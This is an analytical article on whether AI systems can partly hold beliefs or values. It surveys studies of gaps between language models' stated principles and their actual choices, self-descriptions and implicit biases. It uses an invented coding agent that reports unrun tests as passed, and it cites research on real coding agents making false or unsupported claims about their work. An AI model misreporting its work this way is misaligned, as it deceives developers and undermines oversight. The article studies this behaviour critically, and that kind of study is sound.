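# Partial and conflicting beliefs in AI systems: what behaviour shows and what stored representations would add

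## What does it mean to say that an AI system believes or values something?

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. People routinely explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs, and many now talk about AI systems in the same way, saying that a chatbot thinks the shop closes at six or that a coding assistant cares about clean code. Philosophers disagree about whether such talk is ever literally correct. It is especially hard to assess when a system states a principle on request but acts against it in some settings and not in others, because words and actions are the usual evidence for a belief, and here they conflict.

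### How a language model works

Most of the systems discussed here run on a language model, a program that takes the text so far and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program is an artificial neural network, made up of many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts these weights.

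*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Eventually, a model given "To be or not to" puts most of its probability on "be". This base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers train the same network to behave as a helpful and honest assistant, first on chosen examples of prompts with good responses and then on human rankings of responses. Millière and Buckner warn that learning by predicting tokens does not show that predicting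 tokens is all a model does, since the goal of training need not describe everything the trained system can do.

When someone uses the finished model, the network works from the text in its context window, the limited span it can take in at once. This text may include the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and files or error messages. The weights are the same for every user but the text differs, so researchers often use the word "instance" to mean a model together with the particular text in its context window.

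A model can give different answers to exactly the same text because the network produces a list of probabilities and a separate step draws one token from that list at random. The program adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. Users can control the amount of chance with a setting called the temperature, *T*. The program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the token "passed" has probability 0.8 and "skipped" has 0.2 at *T* = 1, the figures become about 0.94 and 0.06 at *T* = 0.5. One answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model tends to do. To measure that tendency, researchers usually run the same prompt many times and count how often each answer appears.

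Developers can also connect a model to tools, so that other software carries out the commands the model writes. A coding agent, for example, edits files, runs tests, and reports to a human on what it did.

### The basic terms

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) illustrates the everyday notion of belief with Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. Her belief explains the walk only together with her desire. Philosophers also use the word more broadly than most people do. In ordinary English, "I believe that…" often signals deep conviction or doubt, but philosophers would also say you believe that you have a head.

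A degree of belief is how confident someone is in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains this number through betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise, so her degree of belief that it is open is 0.75. But confidence may not be the same thing as belief. Someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery can be 0.9999 confident that she will lose and still treat the question as open. She can also believe outright that her son is at school, even though she is less confident of that.

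A value is a lasting tendency to favour some outcome or kind of conduct and to choose accordingly. Philosophers have written more about desire, which is closely related. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's definition: to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Valuing honesty plausibly takes more than that, such as a readiness to hold oneself and others to it. Beliefs differ from desires and values because a belief is mistaken if the world doesn't match it. Someone who believes it is raining on a dry day has made a mistake, but someone who only wants rain has not. A person can have both kinds of attitude towards a rule of conduct, and can believe that the rule is right while caring very little about keeping it.

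A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. For example, salt in a dry cupboard still has the disposition to dissolve in water. A system's dispositional profile for a particular belief or value is the whole pattern of its relevant tendencies across contexts.

A stored representation is an internal state that carries a particular content and can cause behaviour because of that content. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then stops thinking about it. Days later, a video about molluscs reminds Kai of the fact, and Kai tells it to a daughter. Kai's memory seems to have held something with that content in the meantime. Salt, by contrast, is disposed to dissolve in water without storing anything about water. Some AI systems literally store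 sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents in a simulated town, each with a text file of memories and goals. One of these goals was to hold a Valentine's Day party. The weights of a bare language model contain no such readable file.

### An invented case: System A

System A is a coding agent, and both it and its figures are invented. It says that a coding agent should report a software test as passed only if it has run the test. An evaluator runs System A 100 times in each of five settings.

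| Setting | Trials out of 100 in line with the rule |
|---|---|
| Someone asks whether it accepts the rule | 100 |
| It advises someone else | 96 |
| Its own work, with a reviewer mentioned | 95 |
| Its own work, with no reviewer mentioned | 80 |
| Its own work, under a deadline with a broken test tool | 45 |

In the last setting, then, System A reports 55 times that a test passed although it never ran the test.

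Real coding agents show similar but milder behaviour. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents against records of the work, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Probably few of these involved System A's particular fault. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside genuine edits and passing tests. Only 13 of the 339 misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test closer to the invented one. It compares an agent's final message with its command log and counts, among other things,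 runs in which the agent says tests passed but ran none. In the same set of scenarios, most of the fourteen configurations never combined taking a shortcut with reporting the job as done in 12 runs of work. System A's 55 false reports are a clear example, but not an estimate for real agents.

### Three things "partial belief" can mean

Uncertainty about the rule is one thing that "System A partly believes in its rule" could mean, but it explains these figures badly. A single level of confidence should be the same whether or not a reviewer is mentioned, so something else has to account for the fall from 95 to 80 to 45. The 100 affirmations do not rule out uncertainty, because a believer with a degree of belief of 0.7 could also answer yes every time. To detect it, an evaluator would have to ask for a probability or offer bets. The 45 in 100 is a count of actions across runs, which a change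 of temperature could alter, and not a degree of belief of 0.45. Millière and Buckner report a similar objection from Keeling and Street, who argue that user-controlled settings such as temperature distort estimates of a model's confidence from repeated trials.

Or it could mean that System A, like some people, has some of the tendencies that go with a belief and lacks others. A man whose office has moved from the third floor to the fifth gives visitors the right directions and would bet heavily on the fifth floor, but still presses the button for the third on most mornings. This is different from being 60% confident that his office is on the fifth floor. Eric Schwitzgebel's *In Between* (2001) introduced the term "in-between state of belief" for cases where it is not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they fail to believe it. His *Acting Contrary to Our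 Professed Beliefs* applies the idea to people who sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as though they were not. System A's table shows a similar pattern, with perfect assent to the rule at the top and frequent breaches at the bottom, though whether its assent is sincere is a separate question.

The phrase could also mean belief in part of a compound claim. A small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before understanding it. Stalnaker suggests that at some stage the child "half" believes it, because the child can rule out some but not all of the possibilities that conflict with it. System A's rule is compound in a simpler way, since it covers work with a reviewer, work without one, and work with broken tools. Perhaps System A accepts the rule for everything except emergencies. It would then wholly believe a narrower rule than the one it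 recites, and a direct question about broken tools might reveal the exception. The exception would still not explain 20 breaches that occurred in the setting with no deadline.

These readings can hold together, but the mixed set of tendencies is the one that System A's figures most directly display.

### Two questions, and why the wording matters

System A raises two questions. The first is whether it believes the rule, doesn't believe it, or is in some state that neither answer describes. The second is what an evaluator can justifiably say about it from five counts. The evaluator can publish the counts whatever the answer to the first question, but problems arise in the wording that accompanies them.

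Many serious charges presuppose a belief. To lie, on the usual understanding, is to assert what one believes to be false, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that evaluators presume beliefs when they define and measure deception. Whether System A lied about a test depends on what it believed about that test, not on its attitude to the rule. If the broken tool returned garbled output and System A took the output for a pass, it made an honest mistake, and it may value accurate reporting as much as anyone. If the output plainly showed that no test had run, the same false sentence in the report looks much more like a lie. A charge of hypocrisy requires instead that System A does not really hold the principle it professes.

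Yang and colleagues define unfaithful reports without reference to what the agent believes. A report is unfaithful when it contains "false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results", which an annotator can check by comparing the report with the records. In one of their cases, an agent announced that its repair ensured that certain database tables would exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The repair did nothing, because the new routine discarded every command it was supposed to execute. Annotators could establish from the records that the agent's claim was false.

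Neutral wording such as "False report in 55 of 100 trials" gives a developer little basis for predicting what the system will do in a sixth, untried setting. A correct attribution of belief should help there, since much of the point of knowing what someone believes is to predict what they will do next.

### The main positions

What is true of System A depends on the theory of belief. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have the right dispositions. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a stored representation of it that plays the right causal role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind broadly agree with them. Defenders of fragmentation hold that one believer's information can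 be divided into separate parts, which guide behaviour in different circumstances and may contradict each other. Eliminativists deny that anyone, human or machine, has beliefs. Some sceptics deny this only of language models and think that attributing beliefs to them is a category error, while fictionalists would keep attributing beliefs to them as a useful pretence.

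## How far do language models' stated principles and their behaviour diverge?

Researchers have run tests similar to System A's on dozens of real models. They ask a model what it favours, then give it something to decide or do, and measure how far its choices depart from its statements. Most of them borrow terms from economics, calling what a model says it wants its stated preferences and what its choices imply its revealed preferences. The stated-revealed gap is the measured difference between the two. Its size depends partly on the elicitation, which is how the response is obtained, including the wording of the question and the answers it allows.

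### General principles and concrete choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, each about a principle that competes with another. One was whether employees should be paid according to how much they contribute. They asked the models each question in 11 wordings and treated the share of answers favouring a principle as the probability that the model adopts it. GPT-4.1 said yes to pay by contribution in 10 of the 11 wordings, which gives a probability of 0.91. The models then chose between two options in 124 short scenarios, about five for each general question, and the researchers counted how often the choice fitted the principle.

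Their simpler measure is the absolute deviation,

*D* = |Pr(*A* | context) − Pr(*A*)|,

where *A* is the principle that the model favours when asked in general. In a worked example, a model picks a principle in 9 of 11 wordings (0.82) and in 5 of 10 scenarios (0.50), which gives *D* = 0.32. System A affirms its rule every time, so its deviation is 0.20 when no reviewer is mentioned and 0.55 under the deadline. Pooling all three settings in which it does its own work gives 0.27 and hides that spread. Gu and colleagues also pool the scenarios that belong to each principle.

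Their mean deviations by domain were as follows.

| Domain | Scenarios | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 24 | 0.241 | 0.423 |
| Risk | 39 | 0.466 | 0.260 |
| Equality and fairness | 23 | 0.203 | 0.248 |
| Reciprocity | 23 | 0.617 | 0.288 |
| Other, such as cooperation | 15 | 0.321 | 0.632 |
| All 23 principles | 124 | 0.371 | 0.355 |

The two models look similar overall but quite different within most domains. Deviations vary even more between individual principles. GPT-4.1's range from 0.06 to 1.00, where 1.00 is a complete reversal on one question about risk. But each principle has so few scenarios that one changed answer moves *D* by almost 0.2, so the figures for individual principles are rough.

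Some of the deviations also arise because the question and the scenario don't closely match. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then steered a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a departure from utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one with the best total outcome. But GPT-4.1 had only agreed to sacrificing one person to save five, and someone could accept that and still consistently reject sacrificing two.

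When GPT-4.1 was asked to choose a dating partner as "Peter", it picked the more attractive option over the better-paid one. As "Kate", with the same income and the same kind of options, it picked the better-paid one. When asked why, it talked about compatibility and never mentioned gender, which was the only thing that had changed and therefore the cause of the switch. The general question in this example was about what *people* prioritise in a partner, so GPT-4.1 hadn't broken a principle of its own, but its choices were still inconsistent.

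Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

*D*<sub>KL</sub> = Σ Pr(*i* | context) log [Pr(*i* | context) / Pr(*i*)],

summed over the two competing principles *i*. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.697 and Gemini 0.424, and they conclude that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply. The numbers can't support that conclusion. Both measures use the same counts of answers, and the divergence simply penalises a switch much more heavily when the stated answers were nearly unanimous. The researchers use base-10 logarithms and add 0.001 to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If a principle never appears in the stated answers and always appears in the scenarios, the result is log(1/0.001) = 3. Adding 0.0001 instead would make it 4, with no change in the model at all.

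### Letting a model decline to choose

Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison. The model took sides in the concrete scenarios, but it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions on average, even though those questions required one of two answers. The researchers therefore could not identify a stated principle for most domains.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how neutral answers affect the measured gap between stated and revealed preferences. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice, which earlier researchers had drawn from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They measured stated preferences by asking which of two values should generally take priority, covering every pair in five wordings. They measured revealed preferences by having each model choose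 between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, many of which cast it as an AI system doing a job such as monitoring a clinical trial. Each choice counted as a win for all the values behind the chosen action and a loss for all those behind the other. They then ranked the values from the wins and losses using Elo ratings, the method used to rank chess players.

They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For *n* values without ties,

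ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. If a model's rankings of 16 values matched except that the first and last had changed places, Σ*d*² would be 450 and ρ would be 0.34. A low ρ can therefore come from one or two large disagreements as well as from general disorder.

When models had to pick a side in both tests, agreement between the two (ρ) varied widely from model to model. The researchers then added two neutral answers to the questions about values ("equal" and "it depends") and left neutral responses out of the ranking. Agreement with the forced choices in the dilemmas rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for LLaMA-3.1-405B. This suggests that much of that model's apparent gap arose because the test had forced it to rank values it had no firm preference between. However, the new ranking covers only the comparisons in which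 a model picked a side, and between 48.2% and 100% of the answers about values were neutral across the 24 models.

Allowing neutral answers to the dilemmas as well lowered ρ to around zero or below for many models. Some, such as the 8-billion-weight Mistral models, gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, which left very few decisions from which to build a ranking. The drop in ρ therefore shouldn't be read as a sudden collapse in consistency. Answering "it depends" both about privacy and security in general and about a particular case is not a contradiction.

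The answer format affects whether more capable models look more consistent. Among 16 models scored on a general capability index, ρ tended to rise with capability when only the questions about values allowed neutral answers, but had no clear relationship with capability when both tests forced a choice.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by instructing each model to follow its own stated ranking strictly in the dilemmas. This rarely helped, and the Claude models consistently did worse. Having the principle in the context window was evidently not enough to make a model act on it. But a strict ranking of 16 abstract values may be a poor guide to a detailed dilemma, so we can't infer from this result how well models follow a single clear rule like System A's.

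### Short decisions, long arguments and questionnaires

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, varied the length of the models' answers. They tested five families of small models (7 to 9 billion weights each), before and after post-training, mainly on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosure is associated with values such as honesty and courage, and silence with privacy and independence.

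For short answers, a model named only an action. The researchers estimated how strongly it favoured each of 301 values with TrueSkill, a method for rating players in team video games. TrueSkill suits the task because each chosen or rejected action involves several values, just as a winning or losing team has several players. For long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments and put those that reflected its own preferences first. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

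The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, and post-training improved the match modestly. Even among the long answers, lists of 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with lists of 5. The long answers were generally less consistent with one another on 63 questions about public issues, such as crime and automation, than on everyday dilemmas.

The weak correlations are hard to interpret, partly because Nair and Wang scored the short and long answers with different methods, which could produce some disagreement even in a perfectly consistent model. In addition, OLMo's value rankings varied so much from one long answer to the next that they could hardly have matched the rankings from its short answers. Nair and Wang also tested no model above 10 billion weights, so their results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use.

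Comparing models with people helps show how surprising such mismatches should be. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten large models and a group of Americans the same two tests. One was a standard questionnaire in which respondents say how closely they resemble the people in 40 short portraits. Their answers are scored on ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. For the other, the researchers turned 3,000 real requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each offering four actions that expressed different values. Nine models answered the whole set and one answered a tenth of it, while each person answered a sample of just over 100 scenarios.

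The average correlation (Pearson's *r*) between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the 47 people who passed the attention checks. Like ρ, *r* runs from −1 to 1, but it uses the scores themselves rather than only their order. The gap between scores and choices was therefore somewhat larger for the models than for people. The human figure probably understates how closely people's choices match their questionnaire scores, because people gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time when they saw a scenario again with the options in a different order.

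The models' choices across the scenarios resembled one another more closely than people's did. They correlated at 0.99 or above for every pair of models, whereas correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. In this study, the models' choices also depended less on the prompt's wording than their statements about their values did. Across rewordings, the average relative spread was 9.3% for their questionnaire scores and 2.5% for their scenario results.

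### What models say about their own traits

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure people's personality traits, which predict some of their behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same holds for language models. They gave 12 post-trained models one questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. They decided how many cards to turn over in a gambling game, stated their confidence in factual answers and then reviewed it, paired words with social groups, and answered moral dilemmas before and after hearing a user disagree. Each model completed every item 27 times, under different instructions and temperatures.

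About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50% expected by chance. Larger models tended to match those predictions more often, with GPT-4o at 68% and Qwen3-235B at 82%, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues then told the models to adopt personas. An agreeable persona made the models describe themselves as much more agreeable, but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion. A self-regulated persona likewise changed their questionnaire answers but had little effect on how much risk they took in the card game.

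These results show that the questionnaires predict behaviour poorly, but not that the models broke any principle. The tests rest on the assumption that traits should have the same consequences in a model as in a person. Agreeable people may tend to conform, but a model can describe itself as considerate and stick to its view on a moral dilemma without contradicting itself.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models answered its 300 items 30 times each. Their answers fell into five stable groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them for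 the same five traits.

The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them doesn't explain the low average. Raters agreed most about guardedness, where the correlation with self-description was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but raters found it far more guarded. Verbosity was the partial exception, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that estimate is uncertain.

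The models' self-descriptions also depended on the question format. Some questionnaire items asked directly about a tendency, and others described a situation and offered four responses. Both kinds of item covered the same tendencies, but the rankings of the models they produced were unrelated (a correlation of −0.07). So part of the gap between self-description and behaviour comes from inconsistency within the self-descriptions.

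A correlation across models shows whether models that call themselves more cautious than others are in fact more cautious. System A raises a different question, which is whether a single model keeps to its own principle. The correlation would still be perfect if every model fell short of its self-description by the same amount, and it could be close to zero even if all 25 were reasonably cautious. To assess a single model, an evaluator has to compare that model's statements with its conduct.

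### Stereotypes that models reject and reproduce

Bias research comes closer to a case where a model states a principle but doesn't follow it. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai et al., 2024) adapts a test that psychologists use to detect associations people may not admit to. The model receives a list of words and the names of two social groups, and must pair each word with a group and write nothing else.

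*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) scores the pairs by adding the share of negative words among those the model gave to one group to the share of positive words among those it gave to the other, then subtracting 1. If 6 of the 8 words paired with "transgender" are negative and 6 of the 8 paired with "cisgender" are positive, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every pair follows the stereotype.

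Bai and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), these models largely refused to agree with stereotypical statements, and GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests, but the word pairs showed bias in every category. The bias was strongest for race, followed by gender, health and religion, and larger models tended to show more of it.

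Later tests suggest that newer models still have this problem. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* found no bias when it asked models explicitly, but found bias against transgender people in most of the word-pairing tests. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on Straattaal, a Dutch street language with roots in several immigrant communities. All seven linked it to names associated with a migration background, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 showed some of the strongest links. When the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic groups openly, the scores rose, almost to the maximum of 1 in some large models. This is the opposite of what one might expect from a model that avoids bias whenever it recognises the topic. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in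 Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting a model reason before it answers reduces the bias in some cases, so these scores also depend on test conditions.

The word pairs are less clear evidence of a model acting against a principle. A model could pair Straattaal with immigrant names because it has learned who tends to speak it, just as a person can know a stereotype without endorsing it. The negative words are harder to explain this way, but a model that must pair every word with one of two groups cannot refuse. Gu and colleagues' gender example has the same weakness. The general question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupational roles, and the scenario asked for "she" or "he" after a sentence about a nurse. Choosing either pronoun once neither follows nor breaks the principle, so an evaluator would need many such sentences to see whether the choices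 lean one way.

In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT produced biased pairs in the pairing task. When a follow-up question invited it to reconsider, it immediately pointed out the bias and disapproved of it.

### Choices that a model has to carry out

In nearly all of these tests, the "behaviour" is itself an answer to a question about an imagined case. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that when a model in *Alignment Revisited* says what a driverless car should do, it has not faced a choice it could take to be real. The objection applies equally to the dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* and to the Reddit scenarios.

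Their own experiments required 20 models to choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models tended to pick the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting a list alphabetically, more readily than the shorter version of a creative one. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, so models would choose it over an otherwise similar question only about 14% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(310/400)) ≈ 0.14).

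Assistants say that honesty is important when asked, but Wang and colleagues measured only what the models chose. Their figures alone therefore cannot show how far the models' choices diverge from their stated principles. Avoiding an awkward question is also a milder failing than answering it dishonestly.

Records of agents at work usually have the same limitation. The unfaithful reports that Yang and colleagues counted break a rule that most developers would want a coding agent to follow, but we cannot learn from the count alone whether those agents would have affirmed the rule if asked. To establish a gap like System A's, an evaluator needs to ask a model about a rule and also test the same model on a task where that rule applies.

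The studies still provide strong evidence that some gaps are real. GPT-4.1 treats Peter and Kate differently when nothing else substantial has changed, and models that reject stereotypes when asked about them still produce stereotyped word pairs. The gaps also vary by model and subject. Whether GPT-4.1 or Gemini shows the larger gap depends on whether the test concerns risk or moral dilemmas. There is no general figure for the size of the gaps, because a deviation of 0.37 and a correlation of 0.09 across models measure different things. Adding two answer options can also move one model's rank correlation from 0.2 to 0.7, so a single result may reflect the test as much as the model, and evaluators need controls that separate the two.

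## Can a system partly believe something?

If some of the gaps between what models say and what they do are real, dispositionalism is a natural way to describe them. On this view, a belief is a set of tendencies, and a system can have some of them without the rest.

### Belief as a pattern of tendencies

In 1949 the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle described believing that the ice is dangerously thin. The believer says the ice is thin without hesitation, objects when others deny it and draws conclusions from it. The believer also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters. On this view, a belief shows up in many kinds of response, unlike the solubility of salt, which shows up in one.

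Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, made the idea more exact. He calls the cluster of tendencies that people are apt to associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge has behavioural dispositions, such as tending to say so when asked and to go to the fridge when she wants a beer. She also has phenomenal dispositions, which are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise if she finds no beer there. Her cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter further mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

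Schwitzgebel holds that a person believes something when she matches the stereotype for that belief "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". No single tendency in the stereotype is necessary or sufficient. The more of these tendencies she has, and the more central they are, the more apt it is to say that she believes it. How close the match must be depends on why we want to know.

Schwitzgebel models belief on personality traits. A hot-tempered person reacts angrily to small provocations and cools down slowly after a fight, and having the trait is nothing more than having tendencies like these. A person can also have a trait in some areas of life but not others. Schwitzgebel imagines Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. If someone asks whether Villia is honest, a careful speaker will mention the exception instead of saying yes or no.

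Schwitzgebel says less about values, but he thinks desires have stereotypes. If someone loves ice cream on some days and detests it on others for no apparent reason, there may be no answer to whether she "really" likes it. Valuing accurate reports could work the same way. Its stereotype would include reporting accurately when that is to one's disadvantage, minding when others don't report accurately, and correcting one's own mistakes. Conduct presumably matters more for valuing than for believing, since it would be odd to say that someone values keeping a rule she never follows.

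### Which exceptions count

These tendencies hold only if other things are equal. Joe may know there is beer in his fridge and keep quiet because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. He still fully believes it in both cases. But excuses must have some limit, since otherwise we could credit anyone with any belief by excusing whatever behaviour doesn't fit.

Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can state an exact rule. He suggests considering how widely a person who departs from the stereotype in one case is likely to depart from it in others, and how much those departures matter. Joe's stinginess affects only what he tells thirsty guests, and he may be thinking all the while that there is beer in the fridge. If he denied having any, with no reason to lie and no misunderstanding, we would expect him to depart from the stereotype in other ways too, and we would conclude that he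 doesn't realise the beer is there.

System A's broken test tool is an excuse of this kind for not running the test, but it doesn't excuse reporting a pass, because System A could have reported that it was unable to run the test.

### Juliet and in-between belief

Schwitzgebel's main example of a person with a mixed profile is Juliet, a fictional white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling and sincerely defends it. Yet when she looks around her class on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment from a black student surprises her more than the same comment from a white or Asian student would, and this bias affects her grading. When she helps to hire an office manager, it takes more evidence to convince her that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know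 this about herself and be trying to change.

Schwitzgebel discusses Juliet, who argues that the races are intellectually equal but doesn't always react as if they were. Saying that she believes in equality is good enough if we only want to know which side she will take in a debate, but a black student advising another on whether to take her class could fairly say that she doesn't. Schwitzgebel argues that a careful general description should give neither answer and should set out where she reacts as an egalitarian and where she doesn't. He compares her to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. Its owner might call it stable when lending it to a child for games, and unstable when a friend wants to print her dissertation.

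Several philosophers prefer a single answer about what Juliet believes. Some hold that she believes what she judges to be true on reflection, and that her other reactions reflect a different kind of state, which Tamar Gendler calls "alief". Schwitzgebel replies that this view leaves out what her students most need to know. David Hunter's view implies that she believes what her everyday reactions suggest, even though she disowns that belief. But Hunter's view leaves out how she reasons and what she would defend in an argument. Schwitzgebel thinks both sides of her profile are part of what we mean by belief, so neither alone determines what she believes.

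He also thinks that other theories of belief should allow for in-between cases. For example, a stored representation might play only part of a belief's usual role, or a person's behaviour might only partly fit an interpretation.

### Could it be a change of confidence?

Geraldine, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, has a teenage son who smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies this over lunch with a friend, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she sees through his excuses. She is quite confident both times, but in opposite directions, so no single degree of belief describes her.

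In a reply that Schwitzgebel quotes, the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in-between belief might simply be a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context. On this view, Juliet's confidence in equality would be high in a debate and much lower when she looks round her class. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves open what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. He adds that she can have both reactions at once, for example when she undervalues a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

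The lawn example isn't decisive, since Rowbottom could describe her overall attitude by listing her confidence in each context. The essay example is harder for him to explain, because a single level of confidence can't be both high and low at the same moment.

An evaluator can test the proposal on an AI system by asking it for a probability in each setting. Suppose System A gives its rule a probability of 0.99 when a reviewer is watching and 0.5 under the deadline. Rowbottom's description would then fit well. If the system still gives 0.99 under the deadline and then files a false report, a drop in confidence can't be the reason.

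### Does "in-between" explain anything?

Calling Juliet an in-between believer may seem to just restate that her reactions are mixed. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) defend representationalism partly because they think it explains such cases and can give different explanations for different ones.

Moore and Botterill give the example of a fading memory of an old friend's name, Konstantin. After twenty years, you can't recall the name unaided but can pick it out of a list. They say the information is still stored but has become hard to reach. Another example is Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but argues otherwise in debates. They think he has conflicting beliefs, and that the setting determines which one guides him. A third kind of case is a version of Juliet, a character from a 2013 paper by Schwitzgebel. She insists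 that all races are equally beautiful but responds more favourably to images of conventional white beauty. Moore and Botterill suggest she has the egalitarian belief along with some other informational state that affects her reactions unconsciously.

These differences matter to anyone who wants to change the behaviour. A hint helps the person who has nearly forgotten Konstantin's name, but it wouldn't help Antonio, who hasn't forgotten anything. Similarly, if System A loses track of its rule when error messages fill its context window, repeating the rule should help. If it keeps track of the rule but its tendency to finish the job is stronger, a reminder may do little. A developer can't tell from the five counts which of these is happening.

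Schwitzgebel can accept much of this. He allows researchers to ask why a person's tendencies match a stereotype in some places and not in others. He denies only that there is a further question about what she really believes once we know all her tendencies. At that point, he writes, "the case is closed". So the complaint is fair to the label, which explains very little, but the detailed profile is more useful. System A keeps its rule less often as oversight falls and the work gets harder, so an evaluator might guess that it would score between 45 and 80 with a deadline, no reviewer and a working tool. A hundred more trials could prove that guess wrong.

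Moore and Botterill also deny that beliefs resemble personality traits. Greed typically shows in certain kinds of behaviour, but what people do because of a belief depends on what else they believe and want. Socrates believed that his cup held enough hemlock to kill him, and he drank it. One person who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. gets up, while another goes back to sleep. Most people who believe that Napoleon died on St Helena will do nothing about it except say so, if someone asks and they want to help. Moore and Botterill conclude that the stereotype for "there is beer in the fridge" reflects common tastes and customs and isn't what the belief consists in.

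Schwitzgebel can mention desires when he spells out a tendency, because he isn't trying to define belief without reference to other mental states. Moore and Botterill reply that for a belief like "it is 6.30 a.m." the list of desires and circumstances would never end. This is a serious difficulty for a theory of what beliefs are, but less of one for an evaluator studying a rule of conduct, since the rule itself specifies which actions comply with it. The objection still affects how we should read System A's figures, because a false report could come from a weak belief in the rule, or from a firm belief together with a stronger desire to finish, and the count would be the same.

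### Belief without consciousness

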